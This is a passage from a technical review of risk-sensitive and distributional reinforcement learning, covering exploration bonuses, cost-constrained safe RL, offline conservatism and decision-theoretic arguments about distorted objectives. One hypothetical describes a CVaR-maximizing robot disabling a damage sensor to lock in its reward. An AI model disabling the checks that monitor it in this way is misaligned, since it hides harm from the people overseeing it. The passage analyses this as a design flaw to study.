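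The bonus depends on the accuracy of the quantile estimates. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that more accurate estimates made DLTV explore more efficiently. In Prasad's 2026 audit, the false trade-offs between actions in Breakout were as common late in training as early on, so a bonus based on spread may reward network errors that experience does not remove. In *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2021) replace the return's spread with the distance between the distributions that two randomly initialized networks output for an action. This distance indicates how often the agent has tried the action.

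### Optimism that depends on experience

DLTV's multiplier follows the clock, so it fades for an action that the agent has tried twice as fast as for one it has tried a million times. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, tie optimism to the number of trials n instead, and their goal is a policy with high CVaR. They lower the estimated cumulative distribution function:

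$$\tilde F(x) = \max\left(F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},\; 0\right) \quad \text{for } x < V_{\max}$$

The shift moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to V_max, the highest possible return. A standard inequality limits how far an estimated distribution is likely to lie from the true one, so with a large enough c, the shifted distribution is probably at least as high as the true one at every quantile. It is then optimistic for every distortion, including CVaR at any level.

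Suppose V_max = 1, c = 1 and the agent uses CVaR at 0.5. For the earlier action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the shift after four trials is 0.5. If one of those trials was a loss, the shift removes it from the estimate, and the agent tries the action again. After 10,000 trials with losses at the true rate, the optimistic CVaR is 0.64, close to the true value of 0.6. The coin flip's estimate is also optimistic at first, but after about 14 trials with equal wins and losses, its optimistic CVaR falls below 0.1 and the agent switches to another action.

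Keramati and colleagues also use the shifted distribution in the learning targets. An unfamiliar state therefore raises the value of the actions that lead to it, even several steps earlier. In large environments, where the agent rarely visits the same state twice, a density model estimates the visit count n.

In one test, the agent moves along a chain of 25 states and decides in each whether to replace a machine. Replacing it ends the episode, at a cost that falls from about 23 in the first state to 10 in the last. Keeping the machine in the last state costs 8 on average but with high variance, so the best policy for CVaR at 0.25 is to keep it until that state and then replace it. An agent choosing uniformly at random would reach the last state once in about 17 million episodes. The optimistic agent found the best policy quickly, well ahead of agents that explored by occasionally acting at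 random.

It also learned faster in simulated treatments for HIV and type 1 diabetes. For diabetes, Keramati and colleagues tuned the settings on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. The table shows the share of training episodes with severely high or low blood sugar:

| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
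| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Both agents had the same CVaR objective. The optimistic one probably had fewer bad episodes because it found a good policy sooner, since the method has no mechanism for avoiding danger during exploration. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. The agent still selects actions greedily, so better exploration does not remove the failures of greedy selection. Their proof of optimism applies to evaluating a fixed policy and does not cover the search for the best one.

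*Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) applies the same shift to the entropic risk measure, which greedy selection can optimize. With high probability, the agent's initial value estimates in this setting are never below the optimal values.

### Changing the risk level during training

A simpler approach is to start with a risk-seeking distortion and move to the one the designer wants. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2022) tested this on cooperative multi-agent battles in the video game StarCraft II. At first, the agents averaged only the best quarter of returns. Over the next 10,000 to 50,000 steps, the range widened to all returns, and in some runs it then narrowed to the worst quarter. Training lasted 8 million steps.

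| Map | Neutral | Seeking, then neutral | Averse | Seeking, then averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 3s vs 5z (hard) | 42% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| corridor (very hard) | 53% | 66% | 12% | 32% |
| MMM2 (very hard) | 4% | 52% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z (very hard) | 0.6% | 0% | 1% | 9% |

These are final win rates, averaged over five runs. The schedule raised the win rate on six of the eight maps for neutral agents and on seven for risk-averse ones. The gain on MMM2 is surprisingly large for a change that affected less than 1 percent of training. It needs replication, especially since Oh and colleagues tuned the schedule length over three values, and the fixed-risk agents have no such setting to tune.

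Agents that stayed risk-seeking failed on every map. They spent more time moving and less time attacking, perhaps because the best outcomes came from surviving longer. Longer schedules also gave worse results. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a more extreme schedule that starts at the single highest quantile and moves in equal steps to the mean.

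The adaptive agent of Schubert and colleagues is cautious in unfamiliar states and becomes risk-neutral as it gets to know them. When controlling a two-legged robot on rough ground, it fell about a quarter as often as a risk-neutral agent and about a seventh as often as agents with a fixed CVaR level, though agents fixed at levels 0.5 and 0.75 earned higher returns. On an easier walking task, it earned 23 percent more than an agent fixed at level 0.25 but less than the risk-neutral one. Keramati and colleagues instead encourage the agent to try unfamiliar actions. Which approach is better depends on how harmful failures are during training.

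### Random distortions

A schedule that starts with optimism still favors noisy actions early on, and the agent may not recover. *Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a small chain of states. Reaching the left end gives a reward of about 10, while reaching the right end gives about 5 or 13 with equal probability, for a mean of 9. The DLTV agent learned the right end's distribution well but visited the left end too rarely to estimate its distribution. By the time the agent began to try other actions, around step 20,000, its bonus had shrunk, and it kept choosing the worse end.

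The outcome depends strongly on c. With correct estimates and the discount factor of 0.9 used in the test, the noise bonus would favor the right end for about 530,000 steps if c = 50, and for about 70 if c = 1. A designer who does not know the scale of the returns has little basis for choosing between these values.

Cho and colleagues instead draw a new distortion at random for each decision. Their algorithm, PQR (perturbed quantile regression), gives the N quantiles random weights:

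$$\xi_i = \max\left(1 + \Delta_t\,(N x_i - 1),\; 0\right), \quad \Delta_t = \Delta_0\, t^{-1.001}$$

The xᵢ are random positive numbers that sum to 1, and most are close to zero. The algorithm rescales the weights ξᵢ so that they average 1. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted average. The learning target uses that action's unweighted distribution, as in IQN.

Under these weights, the value of the coin flip between −1 and 1 is as likely to fall below its mean of 0 as above it. The flip therefore beats a sure 0.1 less than half the time, and it stops doing so when the weights become nearly equal. Early bad luck also does less damage, because some draws put most of the weight on the better outcomes. A weighted average always lies within the range of the learned returns, so the designer does not have to match a bonus to their scale, but must still set Δ₀, which is roughly the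 number of steps for which the weights remain far from equal.

The exponent 1.001 comes from a convergence proof. The estimated means converge to the risk-neutral optimum if the gaps between the weighted and ordinary means have bounds with a finite sum over all updates. The sum is infinite if the bounds shrink as 1/t, but finite if the exponent on t is slightly above 1. The theorem assumes exact updates for every state and action, so it shows that the random weights don't prevent convergence, but not that they help the agent collect the right data.

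In the chain, PQR's estimates were the closest to the truth. Multiplying DLTV's bonus by a random number that could be negative also kept the agent from getting stuck, which suggests that randomizing the direction of the risk preference does much of the work. Cho and colleagues then compared PQR with published scores on 55 Atari games, as percentages of a human baseline. The "sticky" version makes the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which adds real randomness:

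| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean, sticky | Median, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 559% | 118% | 562% | 93% |
| IQN | 902% | 131% | 940% | 124% |
| PQR | 1121% | 124% | 962% | 123% |

PQR's mean score in the standard version was 1121%, about twice QR-DQN's 559%. The paper reports this difference of 562 percentage points as a "562% performance gain". PQR's median was only 6 points higher than QR-DQN's and was below IQN's. With sticky actions, where a method designed to cope with noise can help more, the median gain was 30 points. PQR beat QR-DQN on 39 of the 55 games.

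### A temporary aid or the goal itself

PQR and DLTV have a risk-neutral objective, and Cho and colleagues present the random criterion as a way to explore without losing it. Such methods should be judged by the mean return of the final policy, and the distortion should be gone before that policy is evaluated. The risk-seeking IQN agent kept its distortion throughout. Its low mean scores show that permanent risk-seeking is a poor way to maximize the mean on those games, but they don't show that temporary risk-seeking would fail.

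When the distorted value is itself the goal, a lower mean return may be expected. In the risk-seeking gridworld test of Ávila Pires and colleagues, the riskiest path returns 2.25 on average and 4.5 at best before discounting, while a safe path always returns 3. A risk-seeking agent that takes the risky path is doing what its designer asked, and fading out the distortion would remove the objective the designer chose. The same applies when a language model is trained for its best answer out of k.

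The two roles can also occur in one agent. In Keramati and colleagues' work, the optimism fades with experience while the CVaR objective stays. Some of the StarCraft agents also ended at a fixed level of risk aversion, but Oh and colleagues report only their win rates. Those results support the claim that the schedule helps agents win, but they do not show whether it improved the worst quarter of returns, which those agents were by then maximizing.

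## Effects on safety-relevant behavior

Bad outcomes may become more common if the environment changes after training. An agent that gives those outcomes extra weight has some protection against such a change, and for CVaR, the size of the change it covers can be stated exactly.

### The worst-case form of CVaR

As earlier sections noted, CVaR at level α is the lowest mean return that an adversary can bring about if it cannot multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α:

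$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_q \sum_i q_i z_i \quad \text{with } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha} \text{ and } \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The return from earlier sections, which is −10, 0, 5 or 20 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, shows why. At level 0.25 the adversary can multiply each probability by up to 4, so −10 can have a probability of at most 0.4 and 0 at most 0.8. Moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one lowers the mean, so the worst case gives −10 the full 0.4 and 0 the remaining 0.6. The mean is then −4, which is the CVaR. For any other return, the adversary also gives each outcome as much probability as allowed, starting with the worst, until none is left, and this picks out the worst fraction α.

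A policy's CVaR at 0.25 in training is a lower bound on its mean return in any environment where no return is more than four times as likely as in training. Similarly, if the average cost of the worst 10 percent of training episodes is within a budget, the mean cost stays within that budget in any environment where no cost is more than ten times as likely as in training.

Every spectral risk measure has a similar worst-case form, in which an adversary can raise the probability of an event from p to at most h(p). Under Wang's distortion with η = −0.75, the adversary can raise a 1 percent chance of disaster up to 5.7 percent, compared with 4 percent under CVaR at 0.25.

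The bound does not cover outcomes that were impossible in training, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Small changes at each step can also compound to exceed the bound. If the chance of slipping doubles on each of three steps, the chance of slipping on all three is eight times as high. The bound also assumes the true return distribution rather than an estimate, and even with the true distribution, greedy agents do not generally maximize the CVaR of the whole episode.

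Schubert and colleagues tested CVaR policies under changes of this kind. In their gridworld, a wind sometimes turns the agent, which can fail only by falling into lava. They computed return distributions for a light south wind that turns the agent 25 percent of the time, and derived policies for CVaR levels between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes in other winds:

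| Wind in the test | Failures at the best level | Average over levels | Failures at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light south, as in training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The strong wind turned the agent 90 percent of the time but always in a familiar direction, and few episodes failed. A light wind from a new direction was much more dangerous at every CVaR level, as the theory would suggest, because it caused turns that never happened in training. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the choice of level matters and the best one varies with the conditions. But with only 100 episodes per level, ten policies with the same true failure rate would show gaps about this wide by chance alone. The test is better evidence that no CVaR level protects against an unfamiliar kind of change.

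### Limits on cost

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning record unsafe behavior as a separate cost and keep the mean cost per episode within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked at the worst episodes instead. They trained five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25 violations per episode of 1,000 steps. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes. These are the results for the easiest of the three tasks:

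| Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO was the only algorithm to keep its mean cost within the budget, but it earned almost no reward, and its worst episodes still cost more than five times the budget. On the other two tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 246 and 455.

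One remedy is to limit the CVaR of the cost. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC; Yang et al., 2021) learns a distribution of future cost and increases a penalty when its CVaR is too high. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that WCSAC violated constraints less often than methods that limit the mean. Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) models the cost with an IQN network. It had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 tasks, with competitive returns. On tasks with a speed limit, its cost was 19 to 63 percent lower than the cost of strong baselines. However, Tetteh and Fleming point out that the tables report only mean cost, so they don't show whether the worst episodes improved.

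Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger types of constraint on the navigation tasks. One used a network with 32 cost quantiles to penalize actions with a high-cost tail. Another added the unspent part of the budget to the agent's state. All four failed in the same way, with the return falling toward zero as the penalty on cost increased, while the worst tenth of episodes on the easiest task still had a cost of about 130 or more.

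On simulated running robots with a speed limit, the tail of the cost distribution was much easier to control. For the two robots with the worst tails, an agent with a quantile cost network and a CVaR penalty became safe in the tail without losing return. Agents that limited only the mean cost but trained with a stricter budget did the same, so a distorted objective was not necessary on these tasks.

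Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A CVaR budget is stricter than a mean budget of the same size. If unsafe episodes cost 250 and safe ones cost nothing, a mean budget of 25 allows 10 percent of episodes to be unsafe, while a budget of 25 for CVaR at 0.1 allows only 1 percent. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes were either too rare or earned little reward. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

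All of these experiments counted violations in simulation, and none measured real-world harm.

### Estimating the tail from few episodes

Better estimates could help with some of these failures. Tetteh and Fleming use the example of a policy that has a cost of zero in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, and its CVaR at 0.1, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is 100. If each episode has a 10 percent chance of being costly, estimating this CVaR from a new batch of 100 episodes gives only about 88 on average. A batch with fewer than ten costly episodes lowers the estimate, but one with more leaves it at 100. On average, such estimates make a policy look safer than it is, though the bias shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

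Agents often have far fewer episodes during training. One of the four constraint types that Tetteh and Fleming tested sets its penalty from the last ten episodes, so the CVaR at 0.1 is the cost of the worst episode. In this example, that cost would be 0 in 35 percent of cases and 100 in the rest.

Assuming a shape for the distribution can make the estimate more stable, but the assumption may be wrong. One version of WCSAC treats the cost as normally distributed, which makes the CVaR at 0.1 equal to the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The example policy has a standard deviation of 30, so this formula gives a CVaR of 63 instead of 100, and the policy would wrongly appear safe under a budget of 70.

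*SteinGate* (2026) notes that methods based on CVaR, and others that fit a curve to the largest costs, depend on statistics of rare events. Cantelli's inequality avoids this because it needs only the mean and standard deviation, which every episode helps to estimate. Under the inequality, the probability of a cost at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). For the example policy, a cost of 100 is three standard deviations above the mean, so the bound is 10 percent, which is also the true probability. The bound would be very cautious for normally distributed costs, which have a 10 percent chance of being more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the inequality to limit the probability of high cost and reports that the estimate remains stable when the permitted probability is small.

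The agent can also learn from near misses, before it hits anything. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot incurs a cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the episode ends when it comes within a shorter distance that counts as a collision. However, a limit on this cost mainly controls how often the robot comes too close, which may not correspond to how often it collides.

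### Caution with recorded data

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try an action to check whether it has overestimated the action's return. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an algorithm called CODAC. Each update lowers all of an action's return quantiles by the same amount, so every distorted expectation of its return falls by that amount too. The reduction is larger for actions that are rare in the data. Bootstrapping passes the reductions back to earlier states, so an action's quantiles eventually fall by the discounted sum of the reductions that follow it.

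Ma and colleagues prove that, in finite problems and with suitable penalties, the learned quantiles lie below the true ones at every level. The agent therefore underestimates its CVaR and its value under any other distortion. The proof assumes that the data include every action in every recorded state and that return distributions have no gaps, which excludes a return that is usually 1 and occasionally −100. An action that is common in the data gets only a small penalty, even if it can cause a rare disaster that the data don't include.

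In their experiments, CODAC learned risk-averse policies for two robot navigation tasks from the data of a risk-neutral agent, while all the baselines failed. It did much worse when Moghimi and Ku later tested it on simulated robots with random penalties. They compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), the risk-neutral method it builds on. Scores again run from 0 (random) to 100 (expert):

| Robot | CQL, mean | CODAC, mean | CQL, CVaR at 0.2 | CODAC, CVaR at 0.2 |
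|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 58.5 | 27.2 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| Hopper | 41.1 | 37.7 | 29.5 | 26.3 |
| Walker2D | 77.8 | 5.7 | 52.0 | 3.3 |

CODAC lowered average return on all three robots without improving the tail on any of them, although the difference on Hopper is well within the variation between training runs. Moghimi and Ku discuss a similar result on simulated HIV treatment. They suggest that the conservative penalty and the risk measure, which CODAC reapplies in each state, may together keep the agent away from high-reward states. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested CODAC's penalty in a scheduling algorithm that maximizes the mean. Average results were at least 1.6 percent worse than with a penalty on the mean alone, but the test did not include a risk-averse objective.

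A risk-averse objective does not always lower the mean score. When Moghimi and Ku's agents learned by interacting with the same three simulated robots, adding a spectral objective to TD3 raised the mean from 82 to 98 on HalfCheetah and from 82 to 97 on Walker2D, and it also raised the CVaR on both. On Hopper, the mean barely changed.

An agent can improve CVaR without reducing other measures of risk. In one portfolio test, optimizing CVaR alone greatly improved the worst three-month returns, but the largest fall from a peak was still 24 percent, the same as for the risk-neutral agent. An objective with 20 percent of its weight on the mean reduced this fall to 15 percent.

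### Altered environments and teams of agents

The method of Queeney and Benosman, which applies Wang's distortion across altered versions of each transition, comes closest to a direct test of the worst-case argument. They prove that their objective equals the worst mean over a set of reweightings of those altered versions. The table extends the earlier comparison in altered environments with three more training methods, and with reward and cost relative to standard safe training:

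| Training method | Tests within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered transitions, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered transitions, Wang's distortion | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Varied simulators, same property as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Varied simulators, a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Occasional interference by an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

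The distortion lowered costs more than the plain average did, without reducing reward. Varying the simulator earned more reward when designers varied the right property, but it gave almost no protection when they varied a different one. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that their own method has a similar limit, because a designer must choose which altered versions to include.

Shen and colleagues' RiskQ algorithm, designed for teams of agents, computes each quantile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles at the same level. This treats the agents' returns as rising and falling together, so the team's distorted expectation is the weighted sum of the agents' distorted expectations, and each agent can choose its own action. In a driving task, two cars had to stay close together on the way to a goal and could crash if they went too fast. With a risk-averse Wang distortion,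 RiskQ learned to avoid crashes completely and had the highest return. In other tasks, the team did badly when about half of its agents used a different risk measure.

In the driving task, as in SENTINEL's highway test, crashes reduced the agents' reward, so mostly the same behavior improved both the average return and the lower tail of returns.

### When the reward is wrong

Some failures would remain even if the agent knew every return distribution exactly. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on its usual route and 11 if it takes a shortcut across a playground, and the reward omits the danger to children. Both rewards are certain, so every distorted expectation values the shortcut at 11 and the usual route at 10. More generally, no distortion will rank a safe policy above a harmful one whose recorded return is higher at every quantile.

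Risk aversion can make a bad reward function more dangerous. Suppose a sensor detects damage in 10 percent of episodes and reduces a robot's reward from 10 to 0 in those episodes. The robot can disable the sensor and receive a guaranteed reward of 8. A robot that maximizes the mean leaves the sensor on, because its expected reward is then 9. A robot that maximizes CVaR at level 0.1 disables the sensor, because leaving it on has a CVaR of 0.

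Designers can respond by treating the reward function itself as uncertain, which Rigter counts as a form of epistemic uncertainty. If the delivery robot's designers assign a 10 percent chance that the shortcut is worth only 5, the shortcut's mean value is still 10.4, but its CVaR at 0.1 is 5. The risk-averse robot then keeps to the usual route. More data on recorded returns can't reveal a harm that the reward leaves out, so this only works if someone has thought of the harm and given it enough probability.

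### Indifference, inaction and extreme precaution

CVaR can also fail to reflect serious harm that the reward does record. If one policy loses 100 in 5 percent of episodes and another loses 100 in 45 percent, both have a CVaR of −100 at level 0.05, and better estimates would not separate them. Rigter's thesis shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR and, for problems with a known model, gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest mean. But the algorithm uses the mean only to break exact ties, so a tiny improvement in CVaR would outweigh any loss outside the tail. A weighted mixture of CVaR and the mean avoids this.

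A risk-averse agent may also do nothing when it should act. Suppose a rescue drone has an 80 percent chance of saving someone, for a return of 100, and otherwise crashes, for a return of −1. Flying has a mean return of 79.8, but its CVaR at 0.1 is −1, so a drone that maximizes CVaR stays on the ground, which has a certain return of 0. Replacing the reward of 100 for a rescue with a penalty of 100 for failing to save the person does not change the decision, because it lowers every return by 100.

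Several changes would make the drone fly. The flight is worth about 15 under an objective with 20 percent of its weight on the mean, and 19 under CVaR at 0.25. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trains a single policy that takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can adjust the risk level later. Designers can also penalize waiting. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a navigation task from the WCSAC research in which the agent loses 0.2 at every time step.

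Direct evidence about inaction is limited. Tetteh and Fleming note that a policy can reduce its cost by not doing the task, so they judge the tail of a policy's cost distribution only together with its return. The agents whose returns collapsed still had high costs in their worst episodes, so they were not safely inactive.

Risk aversion can lead to drastic action if the status quo is itself risky. Suppose an agent manages a power grid that has a 1 percent chance of a failure with a loss of 1,000, and it can shut the grid down at a certain loss of 500. An agent that minimizes CVaR at any level below 0.02 shuts the grid down, even though the expected loss from leaving it on is only 10. If the true chance of failure were 0.4 percent, an agent at level 0.01 would leave the grid on, so a better estimate could change its decision. But even with a perfect estimate, whether it is reasonable to accept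 a certain loss of 500 to avoid an expected loss of 10 depends on whose attitude to risk the agent should have.

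## Whether a distorted objective is a rational one

Some decision theorists object to distorted objectives at any level of caution. Distorted expectations violate the independence axiom, so an agent that maximizes them may prefer one plan at the start and another when it reaches a later choice. The best-known argument that such preferences are irrational is based on the consequences of switching plans.

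### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling the problem. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and decides again at the next choice, without expecting to change its mind. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and does the best it can given them. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and keeps to it.

The two-stage problem from earlier sections separates the three if the agent can decline to enter. Suppose the agent uses CVaR at level 0.3 and first chooses between a sure 0.2 and a lottery. The lottery pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a choice between a sure 0.05 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.6.

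| Agent | First choice | Later choice | CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | lottery | sure 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sophisticated | sure 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Resolute | lottery | gamble | 0.467 |

The naive agent enters because it plans to gamble, but then plays safe. The sophisticated agent knows it would play safe, so it values entering at only 0.05.

Matching these types to algorithms is a matter of interpretation. The clearest naive agent is a planner that finds the best static CVaR plan from its current state, takes the first action, and then plans again as if the episode had just begun. A developer can also build one accidentally by training a network on risk-neutral targets and switching on CVaR only at deployment. These targets are calculated as if the agent will gamble, since the gamble has the higher mean, so the lottery appears to have a CVaR of 0.467. The agent therefore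 enters the lottery, but then plays safe because it is choosing by CVaR.

Greedy distorted selection avoids this mistake because it uses the same distorted expectation to pick the next action in its learning targets. A fully trained greedy agent has therefore learned what the lottery returns if the agent plays safe later, and it takes the 0.2. The label "sophisticated" fits less well early in training, when the agent still predicts its own choices poorly.

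An agent with a stock or running threshold behaves resolutely, since it carries its starting threshold to the later choice and gambles. A policy gradient method that finds the best static CVaR policy stores the same plan in the policy's parameters. But philosophers usually describe a resolute person as sticking to a plan while wanting to drop it, and the threshold agent has no such conflict. Once the threshold is set, the agent maximizes an expected utility, so it violates independence only in how it chooses the threshold.

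An agent with a nested objective never changes its mind, but nested objectives violate a different principle, reduction, under which a gamble in several stages is as good as a single gamble with the same outcomes and probabilities. Nested CVaR values the plan to gamble at 0 with two draws but at 0.467 with one, so an agent with this objective would pay up to 0.467 to see both results at once, even if it had no decision to make in between. Uzi Segal, in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990), showed that reduction, continuity and a version of independence for multi-stage gambles together imply expected utility.

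### The argument from sequential choice

Peter Hammond argued in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) that only the consequences still open to an agent should matter. The agent should then choose in the last part of a decision tree as it would if that part were the whole problem. An agent that does this consistently in every tree must satisfy independence.

The naive agent can make trades that leave it worse off whichever outcome occurs. Suppose it holds a ticket for the lottery that commits it to playing safe. It will pay 0.01 to exchange this for a ticket that commits it to gambling, because that raises its CVaR from 0.05 to 0.457. If it reaches the later choice, it will pay another 0.01 to change back. It ends with 0.99 if it never reaches that choice and 0.03 if it does, while the original ticket would have given it 1 or 0.05.

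A sophisticated agent refuses the first exchange because it foresees where the exchange leads. But, as noted earlier, it would pay to have the safe option removed. If it pays 0.1, it ends up with 0.9 or −0.1, whereas it would have had 1 or 0 if it had entered and gambled without paying. Briggs, in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), raises this kind of objection to Buchak's theory, arguing that an agent can end up with a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in every state of the world.

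Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*, replied that Hammond's rule begs the question. An agent that violates independence cares about risks it has already run, so it has no reason to treat the rest of the tree as a new problem. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather flip a coin than give the treat to either child outright. When her daughter wins, her son asks for another flip, arguing that his mother prefers flipping a coin to giving his sister the treat. She can reasonably answer that he has had his chance.

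In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen (1990) defended resolute choice on practical grounds, arguing that a resolute agent can carry out a plan without the sacrifices a sophisticated agent must make to commit itself in advance. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues instead that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's possible outcomes relate to one another, and that the losses this can cause over time do not make its preferences irrational.

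Skeptics of resolute choice usually ask why anyone would carry out a plan they now want to abandon. The question is easier to answer for software than for people, because a designer can build the threshold in. The resolute agent pays once for the ticket that commits it to gambling, never changes back, and does not need to buy a separate commitment.

But the designer must decide when a plan begins. If the lottery's two draws fall on different days and the agent resets its threshold each morning, it plays safe on the second day. The agent may also have planned with a wrong model. Suppose the first draw pays 1 with probability 0.1, not 0.6. A plan to gamble then returns nothing in 36 percent of episodes and has a CVaR of 0, so playing safe would have been the better plan, but an agent with the old threshold still gambles. It should revise its plan when it discovers that its model was wrong,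 but not when it has the bad luck it planned for, and a learning agent can't always tell which has happened.

The sequential argument is therefore a strong reason not to build naive agents, and a reason to expect greedy ones to make odd purchases. It is much weaker against an agent that keeps to its plan, as long as the plan covers the whole period that matters and is based on a good model.

### Free information and repeated bets

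An expected-utility agent never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it chooses, but a sophisticated CVaR agent may. If it can either commit to gambling now or wait to see whether the first draw pays, it commits now because it knows that a bad draw would make it play safe. A resolute agent, which keeps to its original plan, has no reason to refuse the information.

Another argument is that risk aversion makes little sense when choices repeat. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. The average gain is $125 per flip (the paper gives $250). Under CVaR at level 0.25, one flip is worth −$750 but 100 flips together are worth about $1,400, so an agent that considers each flip separately refuses all 100, even though it would accept them as a package. This is mainly a reason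 to apply the risk measure to the whole series, and it does not show that refusing a one-off flip is irrational.

### Concave utility instead

A designer can also make an agent cautious within expected utility theory, by leaving the probabilities alone and making utility concave in the return. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend this for advanced AI systems, with the exponential utility function

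$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets its caution. With α = 0.01, the system prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It ranks gambles in the same order as the entropic measure from earlier sections.

Thornley and MacAskill point out that this agent makes the same choice about one bet as about many independent copies of it. With α = 0.0004, it values the coin flip above at −$25 and 100 flips at −$2,510. For normal returns, this is because the exponential agent's value is μ − ασ²/2 (the formula Marthe and colleagues print lacks the ½), and the means and variances of independent bets both add up. A distortion instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which grows more slowly than the mean as bets are added. The exponential agent's consistency leads it to turn down the 100 flips, even though their average gain is $12,500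 and the chance of losing money is only about 7 percent.

For any single problem, some concave utility function leads to the same behavior as a spectral measure. For static CVaR, that function caps the return. But the right cap depends on the problem. If every return in the two-stage problem rises by 100, the CVaR ranking of the plans stays the same, but an agent that still caps returns at 1 becomes indifferent between them.

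As earlier sections showed, no utility function over money reproduces the Allais choices, and an agent with a distortion has the same attitude to risk whatever the size of the stakes. If it prefers a sure $4 to an even chance of $10, it also prefers a sure $4 million to an even chance of $10 million. By contrast, the exponential agent with α = 0.01 is close to risk-neutral about a few dollars but prefers a sure $70 to an even chance of any sum. With α = 0.000001, it is nearly risk-neutral about thousands of dollars and very cautious about many millions.

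Exponential utility can also be far more cautious than CVaR about rare disasters. At α = 0.01, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain has a utility above 1. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI therefore gives up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one in 100 million chance of that loss. CVaR at level 0.25 multiplies that probability by at most 4, so the possible loss lowers the value of the gamble by less than a hundredth of a cent.

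### When a reward function is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is, roughly, that maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal can express any goal. Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences this covers. A designer's preferences over possible histories must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and an axiom about time. Without discounting, the time axiom requires that, if t is a single step and A and B are possible futures, a 50/50 gamble between "t, then A" and "B" is as good as a 50/50 gamble between "t, then B" and "A". With a discount factor γ, the option that includes the step has probability 1/(1 + γ) in each gamble.

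Exponential utility passes. If a step gives reward r and the rest of the episode returns Z′, then

$$1 - e^{-\alpha(r+Z')} = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r}\right) + e^{-\alpha r}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha Z'}\right)$$

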